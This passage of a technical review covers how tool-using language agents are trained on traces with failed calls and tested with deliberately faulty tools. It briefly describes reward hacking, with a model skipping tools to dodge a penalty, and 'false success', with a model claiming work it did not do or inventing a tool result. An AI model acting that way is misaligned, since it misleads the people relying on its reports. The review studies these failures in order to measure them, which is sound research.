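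The student, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, learned from a teacher that specialized in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. Training raised the student's success rate on ALFWorld from 12.9% to 85.5% but lowered it on the customer-service tasks of τ²-Bench from 41.5% to 6.6%. An agent in ALFWorld gets information by acting, whereas a customer-service agent often has to ask for it and wait for an answer. After training, the student often no longer waited. In one trace, it asked for the customer's user ID and, in the same turn, looked up an ID it had copied from an example in the tool's description. The tool correctly returned that no such user existed. In 55.8% of its traces, the student made at least one call that needed information or permission it had only just asked for.

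Kong and colleagues then tried leaving some of the student's tokens out of training, in shorter runs of 20 updates:

| Tokens left out of training | ALFWorld | τ²-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | not listed | 11.5% |
| Markers that open and close a call | 76.3% | 4.9% |
| Whole calls, markers included | 79.7% | 3.0% |
| The 5% that the teacher's own training had made least likely | 76.6% | 29.9% |

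Leaving out the call markers made performance on τ²-Bench worse, even though the problem was premature calls. The student may then have received no feedback on when to open a call, including the feedback that would have discouraged premature ones. The rule in the last row compares the teacher before and after its ALFWorld training and drops the tokens that this training had suppressed most. It left out only 19% of the markers that open a call, and 98% of what it removed was ordinary text outside the calls. The harmful feedback was scattered through the student's reasoning, where a mask based on token type could not isolate it.

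### The case for training on tool outputs

There is a reasonable argument for training the model to predict tool outputs, despite the standard rule of excluding them from the loss. A model trained this way may be better at detecting a wrong output than one that has only seen tool outputs as input, because the wrong output can differ from what it would have predicted.

The surprise of an output is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives it. This is the same quantity as in the loss. Suppose a model has seen many calls to the rate tool and gives the value 0.92 a probability of 20% and the value 9.2 a probability of 0.1%. The surprise is 1.6 for the first and 6.9 for the second. The surrounding software could calculate this for every output with little extra computation, since the model has to process the output anyway, and could request a second source whenever the surprise is high.

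Fan and colleagues did something similar with search queries. They sent a query to the real search engine if the model seemed increasingly uncertain as it wrote its first query, and otherwise let the model rely on memory. This cut searches by 20% to 42%. Average scores rose slightly for two models and fell by up to 3.4 points for the other two.

A developer who accepts the argument doesn't have to drop the mask altogether. The loss can include the tool outputs at a reduced weight:

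loss = (loss on the model's tokens) + λ × (loss on the tool's tokens)

Setting λ = 0 gives the standard mask, and λ = 1 removes the mask. In the 395-token example, λ = 0.1 would make the 300 tool-output tokens count as much as 30 of the 95 tokens the model wrote.

The masking experiments in *Search-R1* and *ZEROSEARCH* are good evidence against leaving the mask out of reinforcement learning by accident, but weak evidence against deliberately teaching a model to predict tool outputs. Without the mask, reinforcement learning makes the tool's text more likely after a success and less likely after a failure, so it doesn't teach the model to predict that text. A separate prediction loss would always make the text more likely.

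A better objection to training the model to predict tool outputs is that much of what a tool returns is unpredictable, since the model calls a tool to get information it can't work out itself. A model trained to predict exchange rates will learn the rates from when the developer collected the traces. If the rate was 0.85 then and later moves to 0.80, the correct output will look suspicious to the model, while a stale 0.85 may not. Expectations about the structure of the output should last longer. A model that has learned that the tool always returns a rate and a date could notice when the date is missing.

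A model trained with the standard mask still has expectations about what a tool will return. Before it sees any traces, it is pre-trained on a vast amount of text, normally with a loss on every token, and that is how it knows that a dollar and a euro are worth about the same. Pre-training has also begun to include traces. The pre-training data for *Youtu-LLM*, a model with about 2 billion parameters, included 200 billion tokens of agent traces, 60 billion of them from research tasks. If those research traces had the same proportions as the worked example, about 46 billion of their tokens would be tool outputs, so the choice of mask would affect what the model learns from a large part of that data.

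The masking comparisons in *Search-R1*, *ZEROSEARCH* and *SSRL* measured how many questions a model answered when search worked normally, or when it relied on its own memory. None of them tested the models on tools made to return errors or wrong values. A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same traces, one with λ = 0 and one with a small positive λ, and then give both the rates 9.2 and 0.85. If the argument for prediction is right, the second copy should be better at catching 9.2, but probably no better at catching 0.85.

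## Errors inside successful traces: discard, repair, mask or keep

A trace can end in the right answer even though one of its tool calls failed. A developer can discard such a trace, rewrite it without the failure, keep it but mask the failed step, or keep it whole and train on all of the model's text. The best choice depends on whether the model or the tool caused the failure.

### One trace, four lessons

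Suppose a user asks what an invoice cost in euros, including the bank's fee. A teacher model solves the task in five turns:

1. It opens the invoice, which is for 1,250 dollars and dated 3 March 2026.
2. It asks the rate tool for the rate on "3 March". The tool returns an error, because dates must have the form YYYY-MM-DD.
3. It notes the required format and asks again with 2026-03-03. The tool returns 0.92.
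4. It looks up the bank's fee, which is 2%.
5. It runs 1,250 × 0.92 × 1.02 in a code interpreter, which returns 1,173.

The teacher then answers 1,173 euros. The tool's description gave the date format, so the failed call in turn 2 was the model's fault.

If the developer discards the trace, the student learns nothing from its four good calls. If the developer repairs it by replacing the failed request with the corrected one, the student learns the right date format but never sees the error message. Deleting turn 2 is not enough, because the reasoning in turn 3 refers to the error. If the developer sets the mask to 0 on the model's text in turn 2, the error stays in the context, and the student learns to write the correction after an error message without learning to send the wrong date. If the developer keeps the trace whole, the student learns to send the wrong date as well as to correct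 it.

Fine-tuning pushes a student to match how often each behavior appears in its examples, so the difference adds up over a dataset. Suppose a developer has 1,000 successful traces like this one, and the teacher sent the wrong date format in 300 of them.

| Treatment | First requests the student trains on | Share in the wrong format | Examples of a correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard | 700 | 0% | 0 |
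| Repair | 1,000 | 0% | 0 |
| Mask | 700 | 0% | 300 |
| Keep whole | 1,000 | 30% | 300 |

On these figures, masking looks like the best choice for fine-tuning. It removes the bad examples and keeps the corrections, though it provides 300 fewer correct first requests than repair. Even for a student that no longer makes this particular mistake, the corrections are practice in reading an error message and changing its approach.

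### Masking failed steps

In *SWE-Lego*, Tao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested masking on software repair. They had a large teacher model fix bugs in code repositories, then fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters on about 18,000 of the resulting traces. Traces could run to 100 turns, so even those that ended in a correct fix often contained failed commands.

They found the failures by searching the terminal's output for error messages with regular expressions (text-matching patterns). When a pattern matched, they set the mask to 0 for the teacher's response that had caused the error. Both the response and the error message stayed in the context.

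*SWE-Lego*'s description of its method exempts errors from masking if they came up while the teacher was reproducing a bug or running test files. An agent that sets out to fix a bug usually begins by making the program fail, and an error at that point means the step worked. The paper's introduction, however, lists failing tests among the masked errors. The exemption makes more sense, since running the tests is the right step whether or not they pass.

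The test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports. Tao and colleagues also tried ordering the traces from easy to hard, which gives four comparisons with and without masking:

| Training | 8B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|
| Whole traces, no ordering | 39.4% | 48.8% |
| Masking only | 41.8% | 51.8% |
| Ordering only | 40.2% | 50.4% |
| Masking and ordering | 42.2% | 52.6% |

Masking adds 2.0 to 3.0 points over keeping traces whole in all four comparisons, or 10 to 15 more bugs fixed. Each gain is small, but all four are positive, so the effect is probably real. The comparisons don't test masking against repair or discarding. Tao and colleagues also credit masking with better error recovery, but the five kinds of failure they track, such as editing the wrong lines or running out of turns, don't include a poor response to a failed call.

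The pipeline also repairs some errors. The teacher often sent malformed requests to the file editor, such as one for lines 345 to 381 of a 380-line file. Software corrected these requests automatically, which cut the average trace from 66.6 turns to 62.5. This removed many model-caused errors before masking began.

They also tried adding 4,000 traces in which the teacher found the right file but failed to fix the bug, and the 8-billion-parameter model improved from 41.0% to 42.2%. If failed traces can help, a successful trace with one bad call is probably worth keeping.

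Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) use a coarser mask in *FaithEyes*, whose models answer questions about images by writing code that crops or enlarges them. Each fine-tuning trace contains one or two calls. In a two-call trace, they treat the first crop as unhelpful and the second as helpful, and train only on the response that contains the last call. They argue that the model would otherwise imitate a "deliberately-wrong-then-correct" pattern, cropping the wrong area first because many of its examples begin that way.

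The trace the student reads still includes a judgement of the first crop, such as a note that the object isn't visible, and the student learns to crop again. But the label is based on the call's position in the trace rather than on the image, so the mask may also exclude some good crops. Wang and colleagues call the mask essential for a stable start to training, although none of their ablations removes it.

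### Scoring and rewriting traces

Repair is the main idea of Gong, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Guided by Trajectories*, whose system is called AutoTraj. They took 10,000 questions and had a 7-billion-parameter model attempt each one twice with a search engine and a code interpreter. Of the 20,000 traces, 8,413 reached the right answer. Each of these received a score:

score = 0.4 × confidence + 0.3 × length + 0.3 × (1 − repetition)

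The length term is highest for traces about as short as the shortest correct one for the same question. The confidence term is 0 if the trace contains a word that suggests doubt, such as "maybe", "seems" or "recheck", and 1 otherwise.

A trace must score at least 0.86 to count as high quality. A single "recheck" caps the score at 0.6, so the trace fails however good the rest is. In the invoice example, the trace would fail for the same reason if the teacher wrote "the tool seems to expect another format" in turn 3.

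The threshold left 5,938 traces. A larger model then regenerated the other 14,062, whether right or wrong, under a prompt that also banned words expressing uncertainty. About half of the rewrites (7,178) passed, and these make up 55% of the final fine-tuning set.

One repair closely resembles the invoice trace. The original model ran faulty code, noticed the strange result, rewrote the code and got the right answer. In the repaired version, the code is correct the first time. Gong and colleagues consider this an improvement because the initial error made the reasoning less reliable, but the repair also removes an example of a model catching its own mistake. Gong and colleagues don't say whether the tool outputs in the rewritten traces came from real tools. If the repairing model wrote them itself, the student may be learning from invented results.

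The evidence that repair helps fine-tuning is weak. A model fine-tuned only on the original high-quality traces averaged 28.77 across four benchmarks. Adding the repaired traces more than doubled the dataset and raised the average to 28.84. Gong and colleagues call the loss from leaving out the repaired traces significant, but it is only 0.07 points. With the repaired traces, scores rose by 0.3 to 1.8 points on three of the benchmarks, but correct answers on the 2024 AIME fell from two out of 30 to one.

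Gong and colleagues also paired each repaired trace with its original, trained a separate model to score the repaired version higher, and added that model's score to the reward in reinforcement learning. This raised the average from 28.97 to 34.95, but six more correct answers on AIME account for five of those six points, so the gain is less broad than the average suggests. The method could also make the trained model less robust. A reward model trained on these pairs may learn to score a trace higher because it expresses no doubt, and a model that expresses no doubt is less likely to check an exchange rate of 9.2.

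### Why an outcome reward tolerates failed calls

In reinforcement learning the model writes its own traces, so a developer can't reduce the errors by choosing a better teacher. An outcome reward doesn't distinguish errors from correct steps, because every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. If a rollout of the invoice task ends in the correct answer, 1,173 euros, training encourages the wrong date in turn 2 as much as the correction in turn 3.

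Across a group of rollouts, the effect depends on how often the model recovers from the error. Suppose the model attempts the task eight times, makes the date error in four attempts, and gets six right. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of +0.58 and each failure has an advantage of −1.73.

| | Successes after the date error | Successes without it | Average advantage of rollouts with the error |
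|---|---|---|---|
| Model recovers well | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0 |
| Model recovers badly | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 | −0.58 |

An outcome reward therefore discourages failed calls only to the extent that they reduce the number of right answers. As the model gets better at recovering from errors, the pressure to avoid them disappears. On average, the reward is closer to neutral on these errors than to reinforcing them, although the problem is commonly described as "reinforcing errors".

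In *rStar2-Agent*, Shang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models to solve math problems with a Python interpreter and measured the share of tool calls that failed in rollouts that reached the right answer. The share fell at first, then levelled off at about 15% for a model with 32 billion parameters and about 10% for one with 14 billion, which is roughly what indifference to such errors would produce.

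Shang and colleagues decided against penalizing each failed call, because a penalty can discourage a model from exploring early in training and invites reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the task better. For instance, a model can avoid the penalty by never calling a tool.

Wang and colleagues added a small reward for the share of calls that ran and produced a helpful image. When they gave it only for correct answers, the share of failed calls spiked to about 18%, and the model then all but stopped using tools. Failures stayed low when they gave it whether or not the answer was correct, and the model settled at about one call per question. A reward for clean calls can work, but a small change in its conditions can ruin the training.

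### Selecting, removing and rewriting rollouts

Shang and colleagues leave the reward alone and change which rollouts the model trains on. For each problem the model makes 32 attempts, and training uses 16 of them. Half of the wrong attempts stay, chosen at random, so that the model learns to avoid many kinds of mistakes. Half of the right attempts stay too, but their chances depend on a penalty:

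penalty = (failed calls ÷ all calls) + format penalty

A rollout with no tool calls gets a penalty of 0.5 in the first term, to encourage tool use. The format penalty applies to missing or repeated answers. A rollout's probability of selection is inversely proportional to its total penalty, so a rollout with one failed call in five gets twice the weight of a rollout with two in five. Rollouts that make calls without any errors are favored over both.

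In a comparison over 300 updates, the 14-billion-parameter model did better on both the 2024 and 2025 AIME with this selection than without it, and its solutions were shorter. Failed calls also kept declining instead of levelling off. The disadvantage is that generating extra rollouts slows training. *CLEANER* (Xu, Chen and Li, 2026) reports that generating rollouts usually takes more than 80% of the time in this kind of training. At 80%, doubling the number of rollouts would make each update take about 1.8 times as long.

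The trained model could still recover from its own errors. In one of Shang and colleagues' examples, a call to an algebra library crashes, and the model reads the error message, tries a simpler approach and gets the right answer. This is a single chosen example, but the recovery isn't surprising, because selection reduces the number of recoveries without removing them all, especially on hard problems, where few successful rollouts are free of errors.

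*SimpleTIR* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses a mask to exclude a whole rollout from the update if it contains even one "void turn", a turn with neither a complete block of code nor a final answer. Such a turn might be a fragment of code or a passage of repetitive text.

Tool outputs can look unlike the text a model was pre-trained on, and after reading several of them the model may start to write very improbable tokens. In a failed rollout, these tokens can cause very large updates that destabilize training. The size of an update depends on the ratio of a token's current probability to its probability when the model wrote it. The usual clipping limits how much a token in a good rollout can gain, but it doesn't limit this ratio for a token in a bad rollout whose probability has risen. For example, if a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.002 after a few updates, the ratio is 20,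 and with an advantage of −1 the token counts 20 times as much as it would at a ratio of 1.

Removing these rollouts made a large difference for a 7-billion-parameter model:

| Treatment of rollouts | 2024 AIME |
|---|---|
| Train on all of them | 20.8 |
| Mask the least probable tokens | 23.3 |
| Stop at a void turn but train on the rollout | 26.1 |
| Mask the tokens with the highest ratios | 26.3 |
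| Remove rollouts with void turns | 50.5 |

The rule discards traces, but it removes few recoveries. Void turns are rare in successful rollouts, and a turn whose code crashes is not void, because its code block is complete. Xue and colleagues used another language model to classify the correct solutions of their 32-billion-parameter model, and found error correction in 38.0% of them. The figure was 25.8% for ReTool, a comparable model whose training began with supervised fine-tuning. The higher figure could also mean that their model makes more errors to correct, but it shows that the filter left error correction intact.

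CLEANER removes recoveries on purpose. When a call fails during a rollout, the software lets the model read the error and try again, up to a set number of attempts. If a retry runs, the software goes back to the point of failure, substitutes the working call, and continues the rollout as if the first attempt had succeeded.

How much the software replaces depends on how similar the failed and corrected code are. If they are nearly the same, the original reasoning was probably sound, and the software changes only the code. If they differ a lot, it also replaces that reasoning with what the model wrote after reading the error. In the invoice trace, the failed and corrected requests are nearly the same, so the model's plan to look up the rate for 3 March would stay, followed directly by a request with the date in the right format.

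The model wrote the correction with the error message in its context, so the training program has to recalculate the correction's probability without it. Suppose the model gives the right date format a probability of 90% after reading the error but only 40% before. Training in the cleaned context raises the 40%, which teaches the model to use the right format at the first attempt, without the error message. The case with replaced reasoning is more complicated because that reasoning may still mention an error that the trace no longer contains.

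Xu and colleagues compared CLEANER with the same training on whole rollouts, using a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The last column shows DemyAgent, which started from the same base model and trained for three times as many updates.

| Test | Whole rollouts, 250 updates | CLEANER, 250 updates | DemyAgent, 750 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (math) | 59.4 | 67.1 | 70.0 |
| AIME 2024 (math) | 66.7 | 72.7 | 72.6 |
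| GPQA (science) | 56.9 | 60.2 | 58.5 |
| LiveCodeBench, all problems (programming) | 49.5 | 54.9 | 51.7 |
| LiveCodeBench, version 6 | 26.6 | 26.8 | 26.8 |

These are good results for a method that needs no extra rollouts. The improvement is much larger than the one from masking in *SWE-Lego*, but the two are hard to compare because the tasks and training methods differ.

For another model, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, Xu and colleagues applied CLEANER to only 70% of the rollouts and left the other 30% unchanged so that the model would not lose its ability to debug. This worry is reasonable, because a model that trains only on immediate success gets no practice in reading error messages. But the comparison above doesn't show whether the precaution works, because it covers only the 4-billion-parameter model, which did not use the mixture, and it measures correct answers rather than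 recoveries from errors. A proper test would vary the share of cleaned rollouts from 0% to 100%, then give each model failing code and count how often it finds the fault.

### When the tool is at fault

The model itself causes almost all the errors that these methods clean up: malformed arguments, crashing code, crops of the wrong part of an image and overly broad searches. A Python interpreter that reports a syntax error is working properly, though *rStar2-Agent* and *CLEANER* describe failed calls as noise from the environment. Even the timeouts in *rStar2-Agent* come mostly from code that is too slow or never finishes.

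The argument for removing these errors is that the call was a mistake that training would copy and a better call would have avoided. None of this applies to a tool fault. Suppose the teacher correctly sends 2026-03-03 in turn 2 and the request times out. In turn 3 it sends the same request again and gets 0.92. The rest of the trace is unchanged.

Discarding this trace removes a correct request and an example of a sensible retry. Keeping it whole does no harm, since the model wrote nothing it shouldn't write again. Repair and masking deserve more attention, because the published methods would apply them automatically.

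A pattern that searches for error messages would match the timeout notice and wrongly mask the correct request in turn 2. This does little harm, because the student loses only one example of a correct call and still trains on the retry.

CLEANER would compare the failed call with the successful one, find them identical, and replace the timeout with the second call's output. The model's request was already right, so this corrects no mistake. It only deletes the retry and makes the tool appear to have worked the first time.

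Selecting rollouts by their number of failed calls could do more damage. At the 5% fault rate used earlier, about 40% of ten-call rollouts contain a fault. If 16 of 32 rollouts succeed and the faults are spread evenly, about ten of the successes have no faults and six have at least one. The method keeps eight successes and favours those with no failed calls, so it may keep none of the six. It also keeps eight of the 16 failed rollouts at random, and about three of those would contain a fault.

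The model would then encounter faults mainly in rollouts with a negative advantage, so training would make even its sensible retries less likely. This seems unintended. The rule was designed for an interpreter that rarely fails on its own, where the number of failed calls is a fair measure of how well the model writes code. With an unreliable tool, that number partly reflects chance failures of the tool.

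Some other cleaning rules can also penalize or remove good responses to faults. When Shang and colleagues filtered out successful rollouts with repetitive text, the model's scores fell. The filter had removed rollouts in which the model called a tool twice with slightly different inputs to check a result. A retry after a timeout repeats the call word for word, so a filter like this would be even more likely to catch it. AutoTraj's list of doubtful words would penalize a model that "rechecks" a suspicious rate with a second service. The void-turn rule would remove a rollout in which the model reports an outage without giving a final answer in the expected format.

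One argument for cleaning partly applies to tool faults too. Error messages take up space in the context and can distract the model from the task, whether the model or the tool caused them. The model can reduce this problem by making fewer errors of its own, but tools will still fail after deployment, so it has to learn to work with those error messages in its context.

A trace with a tool fault can also contain mistakes by the model. If the teacher retries a dead service 12 times before trying another, the first request was correct but most of the retries were not. If it invents a rate after a timeout and corrects it later, inventing the rate was an error even though the timeout wasn't. The developer therefore has to judge each step separately, by whether it was reasonable given what the model had read so far.

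Cleaning still helps when the errors are the model's own. *SWE-Lego*, *rStar2-Agent* and CLEANER report gains on ordinary benchmarks, and a model that writes better calls is more useful even when its tools are unreliable. These benchmarks can't show whether cleaning makes a model worse at handling tool faults. *RS-Claw-Evolution*, covered in a later section, compares traces with and without errors more directly.

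### A rule for choosing

The choice comes down to who caused the failure and what the model did next.

| What happened | Treatment |
|---|---|
| The call was correct, the tool failed, and the model responded sensibly | Keep the whole trace |
| The call was wrong, and the model corrected it after reading the error | Mask the failed call and train on the correction |
| The call was correct, but the model responded badly before it recovered | Mask the bad response and keep the rest |
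| The model ignored or contradicted a tool output and still got the right answer | Repair the trace by running the tools again, or discard it |

To apply the rule, a developer has to know whether the model or the tool caused a failure. Error codes help, and so does the next call. If the same request fails and then succeeds with nothing else changed, the tool caused the failure. CLEANER already compares the two calls, so it could use the comparison to leave such cases unchanged. Persistent faults are harder to identify this way because no later call succeeds. For those, the developer can check the request against the tool's description or repeat it in a copy of the environment that is known to work.

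In reinforcement learning, it can also make sense to replace or filter out the model's own errors, since a small model may fail so often that it learns little else. A developer who does this should exclude tool faults from the count of failed calls and leave some rollouts uncleaned. Another option is to mask failed calls only in successful rollouts. The model would then get no credit for an error when it recovers, but would still be discouraged from making it when it doesn't. If the dataset has too few recoveries, the developer can also write some, which a later section covers.

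When it isn't clear whether the model or the tool caused a failure, masking the failed call is the safest choice for fine-tuning. If the call was correct, the student loses only that one example of a correct call. Discarding or repairing the trace would also remove the example of recovering from the failure.

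## Testing a model with tools that fail on purpose

In an ordinary benchmark the tools almost always work, so the score shows little about how a model handles tool faults. A fault-injection test runs the same tasks twice, once with working tools and once with tools that the tester makes fail. The robustness gap is the success rate with working tools minus the success rate with faults. If a model completes 80% of tasks normally and 55% with faults, the gap is 25 points.

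Published gaps range from about 4 points to more than 50. Much of the variation comes from how the testers built the faults and what they counted as success.

### Building the test

The faults come from a layer of code between the model and its tools. It receives each call and returns either the real output or a faulty one, such as a timeout notice or a wrong exchange rate. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) puts this layer around tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard. The tools in these tasks, which include a file system and a travel-booking service, are Python programs that run on the tester's machine, so the tester can inspect everything the model changed.

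The tester first has to choose which calls get a fault. Kraishan's layer injects one fault per task, on the first suitable call after a set point. Gupta (2026), in *ReliabilityBench*, gives every call a chance of failing, which is 17.5% at the level tested. This is closer to how real services behave, but at that rate about 38% of five-call attempts would have no faults, and including them in the average makes the faults look less harmful.

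*AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) injected noise early, midway or late in a task, and most models did worst when it came midway. Wang and colleagues suggest that noise does less harm at the start, when a model is still cautious, and at the end, when it has few choices left.

*Beyond Perfect APIs* (2026) used a language model to rate how likely each tool was to have each kind of problem in real use, and included only the likely combinations. A stock-price tool, for example, returns sponsored results along with the price.

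The next choice is whether the real action still happens. In Gupta's design, a fault that a retry can clear returns an error without running the tool, while other faults run the tool and alter its output. Kraishan's wrong-value fault also runs the call and changes only what the model reads. Gupta's design leaves out the case where a booking goes through but the confirmation gets lost. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, point out that a timeout doesn't prove the action failed, though they didn't test this case either. A tester could test it by making the booking, returning a timeout and counting the bookings at the end.

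The tester also decides how long the fault lasts. A fault that clears after one call tests whether the model retries, and a lasting fault tests whether it finds another route or stops. For a fair comparison, every model should face the same faults. *ToolMisuseBench* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) provides 6,800 tasks with faults that a tester can replay exactly, under fixed limits on steps, calls and retries.

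A planned fault may never occur, because the model may not call the tool it targets. Two of Kraishan's faults target a particular tool, which the layer picks from the task's known solution, but the models called that tool in only 71% and 74% of trials. Kraishan excluded the 226 of 1,920 trials in which the planned fault never fired. This is sensible, but it means the models' own tool calls partly determined which trials were counted. Before collecting data, Kraishan checked every task to confirm that clean runs contained no injected faults, that each fault fired exactly once, and that wrong values kept the right type and did not change the underlying data.

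Finally, the task has to remain solvable, or a failure isn't evidence about the model. In *Beyond Function Calling*, Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026) ran the intended recovery for each of 1,250 candidate tasks and found that it still led to the right answer for 1,142. After repairs, removals and human review, 1,106 tasks remained.

Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ToolRobustBench*, checked afterwards whether a group of cases with evidence missing from the tool's output could still be solved. At the heaviest setting, all seven models failed the same 47 of 48 cases, and a human annotator could recover all or part of the answer in only seven of 20. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the failures don't come from unsolvable tasks. That is convincing for the lightest setting, where the annotator recovered all 20 answers, but at the heaviest setting most of the answers seem to be gone. A model that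 reports the missing data there is right to do so, but the benchmark marks it wrong.

The software around the model can also fail. Woo and colleagues ran Kraishan's tasks on open models, using three common programs for serving models. Software errors ended 391 runs, all with Llama-3.1-8B. One program could not read the model's tool calls, and the other two rejected its message history. On average, Llama's runs matched 34% to 41% of the expected end state in these programs, compared with 81% to 85% in Woo and colleagues' own program. Someone who saw only the lower scores might conclude that Llama can't cope with faults.

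The position of an error message affects the test result. When Woo and colleagues left a temporary error in the tool output, five of six open models repeated the call in at most 37% of cases, although that was the right response. When they moved the same error into a note in the user's message, those five almost always responded correctly. A fault-injection score therefore depends on both the model and the software around it.

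### What to measure

A model can go wrong at several points after a fault, and each needs its own measure. The definitions below follow Kraishan's, except the one for false success, which Kraishan didn't score.

| Measure | What counts |
|---|---|
| Noticing | The model's next message treats the tool output as a problem |
| Changing plan | The next call uses a different tool or different arguments |
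| Recovering | The task ends in the same state as a run without the fault |
| Repeating | After the fault, three or more calls in a row go to the same tool |
| False success | The model says it completed something it didn't, or presents an invented result as real |
| Extra cost | Steps taken, minus the same model's average on that task without a fault |

Changing plan is not always good. After a timeout, the best response may be to send exactly the same call again.

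To score recovery, Kraishan compares the data at the end of the task with the data at the end of a clean run by the same model:

agreement = matching fields ÷ fields in the clean run

Only an agreement of 1 counts as recovery. The baseline is the model's own clean run, so a model that could never do the task isn't penalized for failing to recover.

Final success combines these measures. Suppose a user asks a model to convert a 1,250 dollar invoice to euros and enter the amount in a ledger, and the exchange-rate tool wrongly returns 0.85 instead of 0.92. A model that uses this rate enters 1,062.50 euros and fails. A model that tries to verify the rate, finds no second source and leaves the ledger blank with an explanation also fails, although its user is much better off.

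Success can be just as misleading. If the rate tool times out and the model makes up a rate that happens to be 0.92, it enters 1,150 euros and passes. A model that retries and gets the real rate also passes. The developer would want to train these two models quite differently, but they get the same score if it is based on the ledger.

### Loud failures and quiet failures

Kraishan tested six models: Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without extended thinking, DeepSeek's R1 and V3, and the thinking and instruct versions of Qwen3. Each model attempted 24 tasks twice under each of five conditions, for a total of 1,440 trials. Kraishan then ran the two Claude configurations again with an extra instruction in the prompt, adding 480 trials.

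Three of the faults came with an error message. These were a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter. The fourth was a wrong value of the right type, returned without an error message, such as a number off by 20% to 60% or a list missing one item. A second language model, which was not told whether there had been a fault, judged whether the tested model had treated the output as a problem.

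| Condition | Treated output as a problem | Same end state as a clean run | Extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 26.8% | 63.3% | 0.0 |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% | 0.5 |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% | 1.5 |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% | 1.9 |
| Wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% | 0.6 |

Models treated the output as a problem in 91.3% of explicit failures overall, and in 58.8% of silent ones. The 26.8% for fault-free trials is important for reading both numbers, because it shows how often a model complains, or the judge thinks it does, when the call has in fact succeeded. If that happens equally often in trials with faults, the share of silent failures that models really noticed is

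(0.588 − 0.268) ÷ (1 − 0.268) = 0.44

or 44%. The same calculation gives 88% for explicit failures. The gap between the two is therefore probably wider than the raw figures suggest.

The recovery column shows a 59.6% success rate after a timeout, but the timeout accounts for less than 4 points of the shortfall. Two clean runs of the same task by the same model ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, because models make different choices from run to run. The timeout's effect is within this normal variation, as are the effects of the wrong values and, in the main analysis, the renamed parameter.

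Wrong values look harmless here partly because the measure covers only changes to stored data. A model that gives the user a wrong exchange rate but changes no stored data still counts as fully recovered.

A missing tool clearly reduced recovery, to 39.9%, though it's less clear what we can conclude about the models from this. Kraishan writes that recovery was always possible because later calls worked normally, but also calls the missing tool the one fault that no retry can undo. If the tool stayed unavailable and no other tool did the same job, the model could not have reached the normal end state, and would have been counted as failing even if it honestly reported the problem.

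Models then called the same tool at least three times in a row in 12.5% to 22.2% of trials, depending on the type of fault. They repeated the exact same call that often in under 2% of trials, so in most of these cases they changed the arguments. There is no matching figure for trials without faults, where a model might also have good reasons to call one tool several times.

The thinking models did not do better than the others. Across 450 matched pairs of trials, they noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often and changed their plans 10.4 points more often. The 2.4-point difference in recovery was too small to be reliable. Kraishan concludes that models that deliberate more are not necessarily more cautious.

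I would be careful with that conclusion, though, for reasons to do with the measure.

The judge relies on what a model writes, so a model that notices a fault and works around it without saying so counts as not noticing. Models that change plan more often and comment less would fit this pattern. DeepSeek-R1 also wrote some of its tool calls as ordinary text, so they never ran.

Results for thinking on other benchmarks are mixed. Wang and colleagues tested models under tool noise on the customer-service tasks of τ²-Bench. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's score fell by 16 points with thinking and 23 without, while Qwen3-Max's fell by 31 points with thinking and 23 without. In Tian and colleagues' test, a Qwen 3.5 model solved 41.9% of tasks with thinking and 37.2% without.

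The extra instruction in the two Claude configurations asked the model to check the result of every call. It made no measurable difference to whether the model noticed tool failures. The test covered only one sentence on one model family, so a more specific instruction might still help.

The study ran 1,920 trials but used only 24 tasks, and trials on the same task tend to have similar results. The 95% confidence interval for the rate of noticing silent failures is therefore wide, from 45.7% to 71.2%. It still doesn't overlap with the interval for explicit failures, which starts at 88.3%.

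The judge is a weaker part of the study. Kraishan compared its labels with one human's on 92 trials, and they agreed on 85.9%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.69. This agreement is high enough to support a gap of 32 points, but errors by the judge could explain differences of a few points between models.

### How the other benchmarks compare

The five other benchmarks differ so much in design that their gaps can't be ranked against each other.

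| Benchmark | What goes wrong | Working tools | With faults | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta, January 2026 | 17.5% chance of a fault per call | not listed | not listed | 7.5 to 10 |
| *Beyond Perfect APIs*, January 2026 | Irrelevant content in outputs | 59.8% | 47.0% | 12.8 |
| Wang and colleagues, February 2026 | Tool noise on τ²-Bench | 63.6% | 41.8% | 21.8 |
| Tian and colleagues, June 2026 | Five kinds of recoverable fault | not listed | not listed | about 35 to 50 |
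| Zheng and colleagues, August 2026 | Altered tool outputs | 97.9% | 45.5% | 52.4 |

The figures for Wang and colleagues are averages over the 25 model configurations they list, and those for Tian and colleagues come from five models on a sample of 200 tasks.

Gupta measured the small gap on 20 short tasks with two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, that were already old in January 2026. The paper's headline drop, from 96.9% to 88.1%, came from rewording the tasks, not from tool faults. Gupta also reports that rate limits did the most damage, but they differed from a mixture of faults by only two trials out of 80.

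The headline figure in *Beyond Perfect APIs* also needs correcting. Irrelevant content lowered the average score of ten models, the newest from 2025, from 59.8% to 47.0%, a relative drop of 21%. The paper reports a 27.3% drop, which seems to come from dividing the loss by the lower score.

Wang and colleagues report an average drop of 20.8%, which appears to be a relative figure that combines tool noise with confusing user messages. Tool noise alone did more harm. For GPT-5.2, the success rate on τ²-Bench fell from 81% to 61%. They generated the noise with a language model, whose prompt they had tuned to make a strong reference model fail while keeping the task solvable. This noise is probably harder to handle than ordinary faults. They also propose a stricter measure of success that requires every step to be valid as well as the result. This is a poor measure of recovery, because a model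 that accepts a wrong output for one step and then corrects itself would fail.

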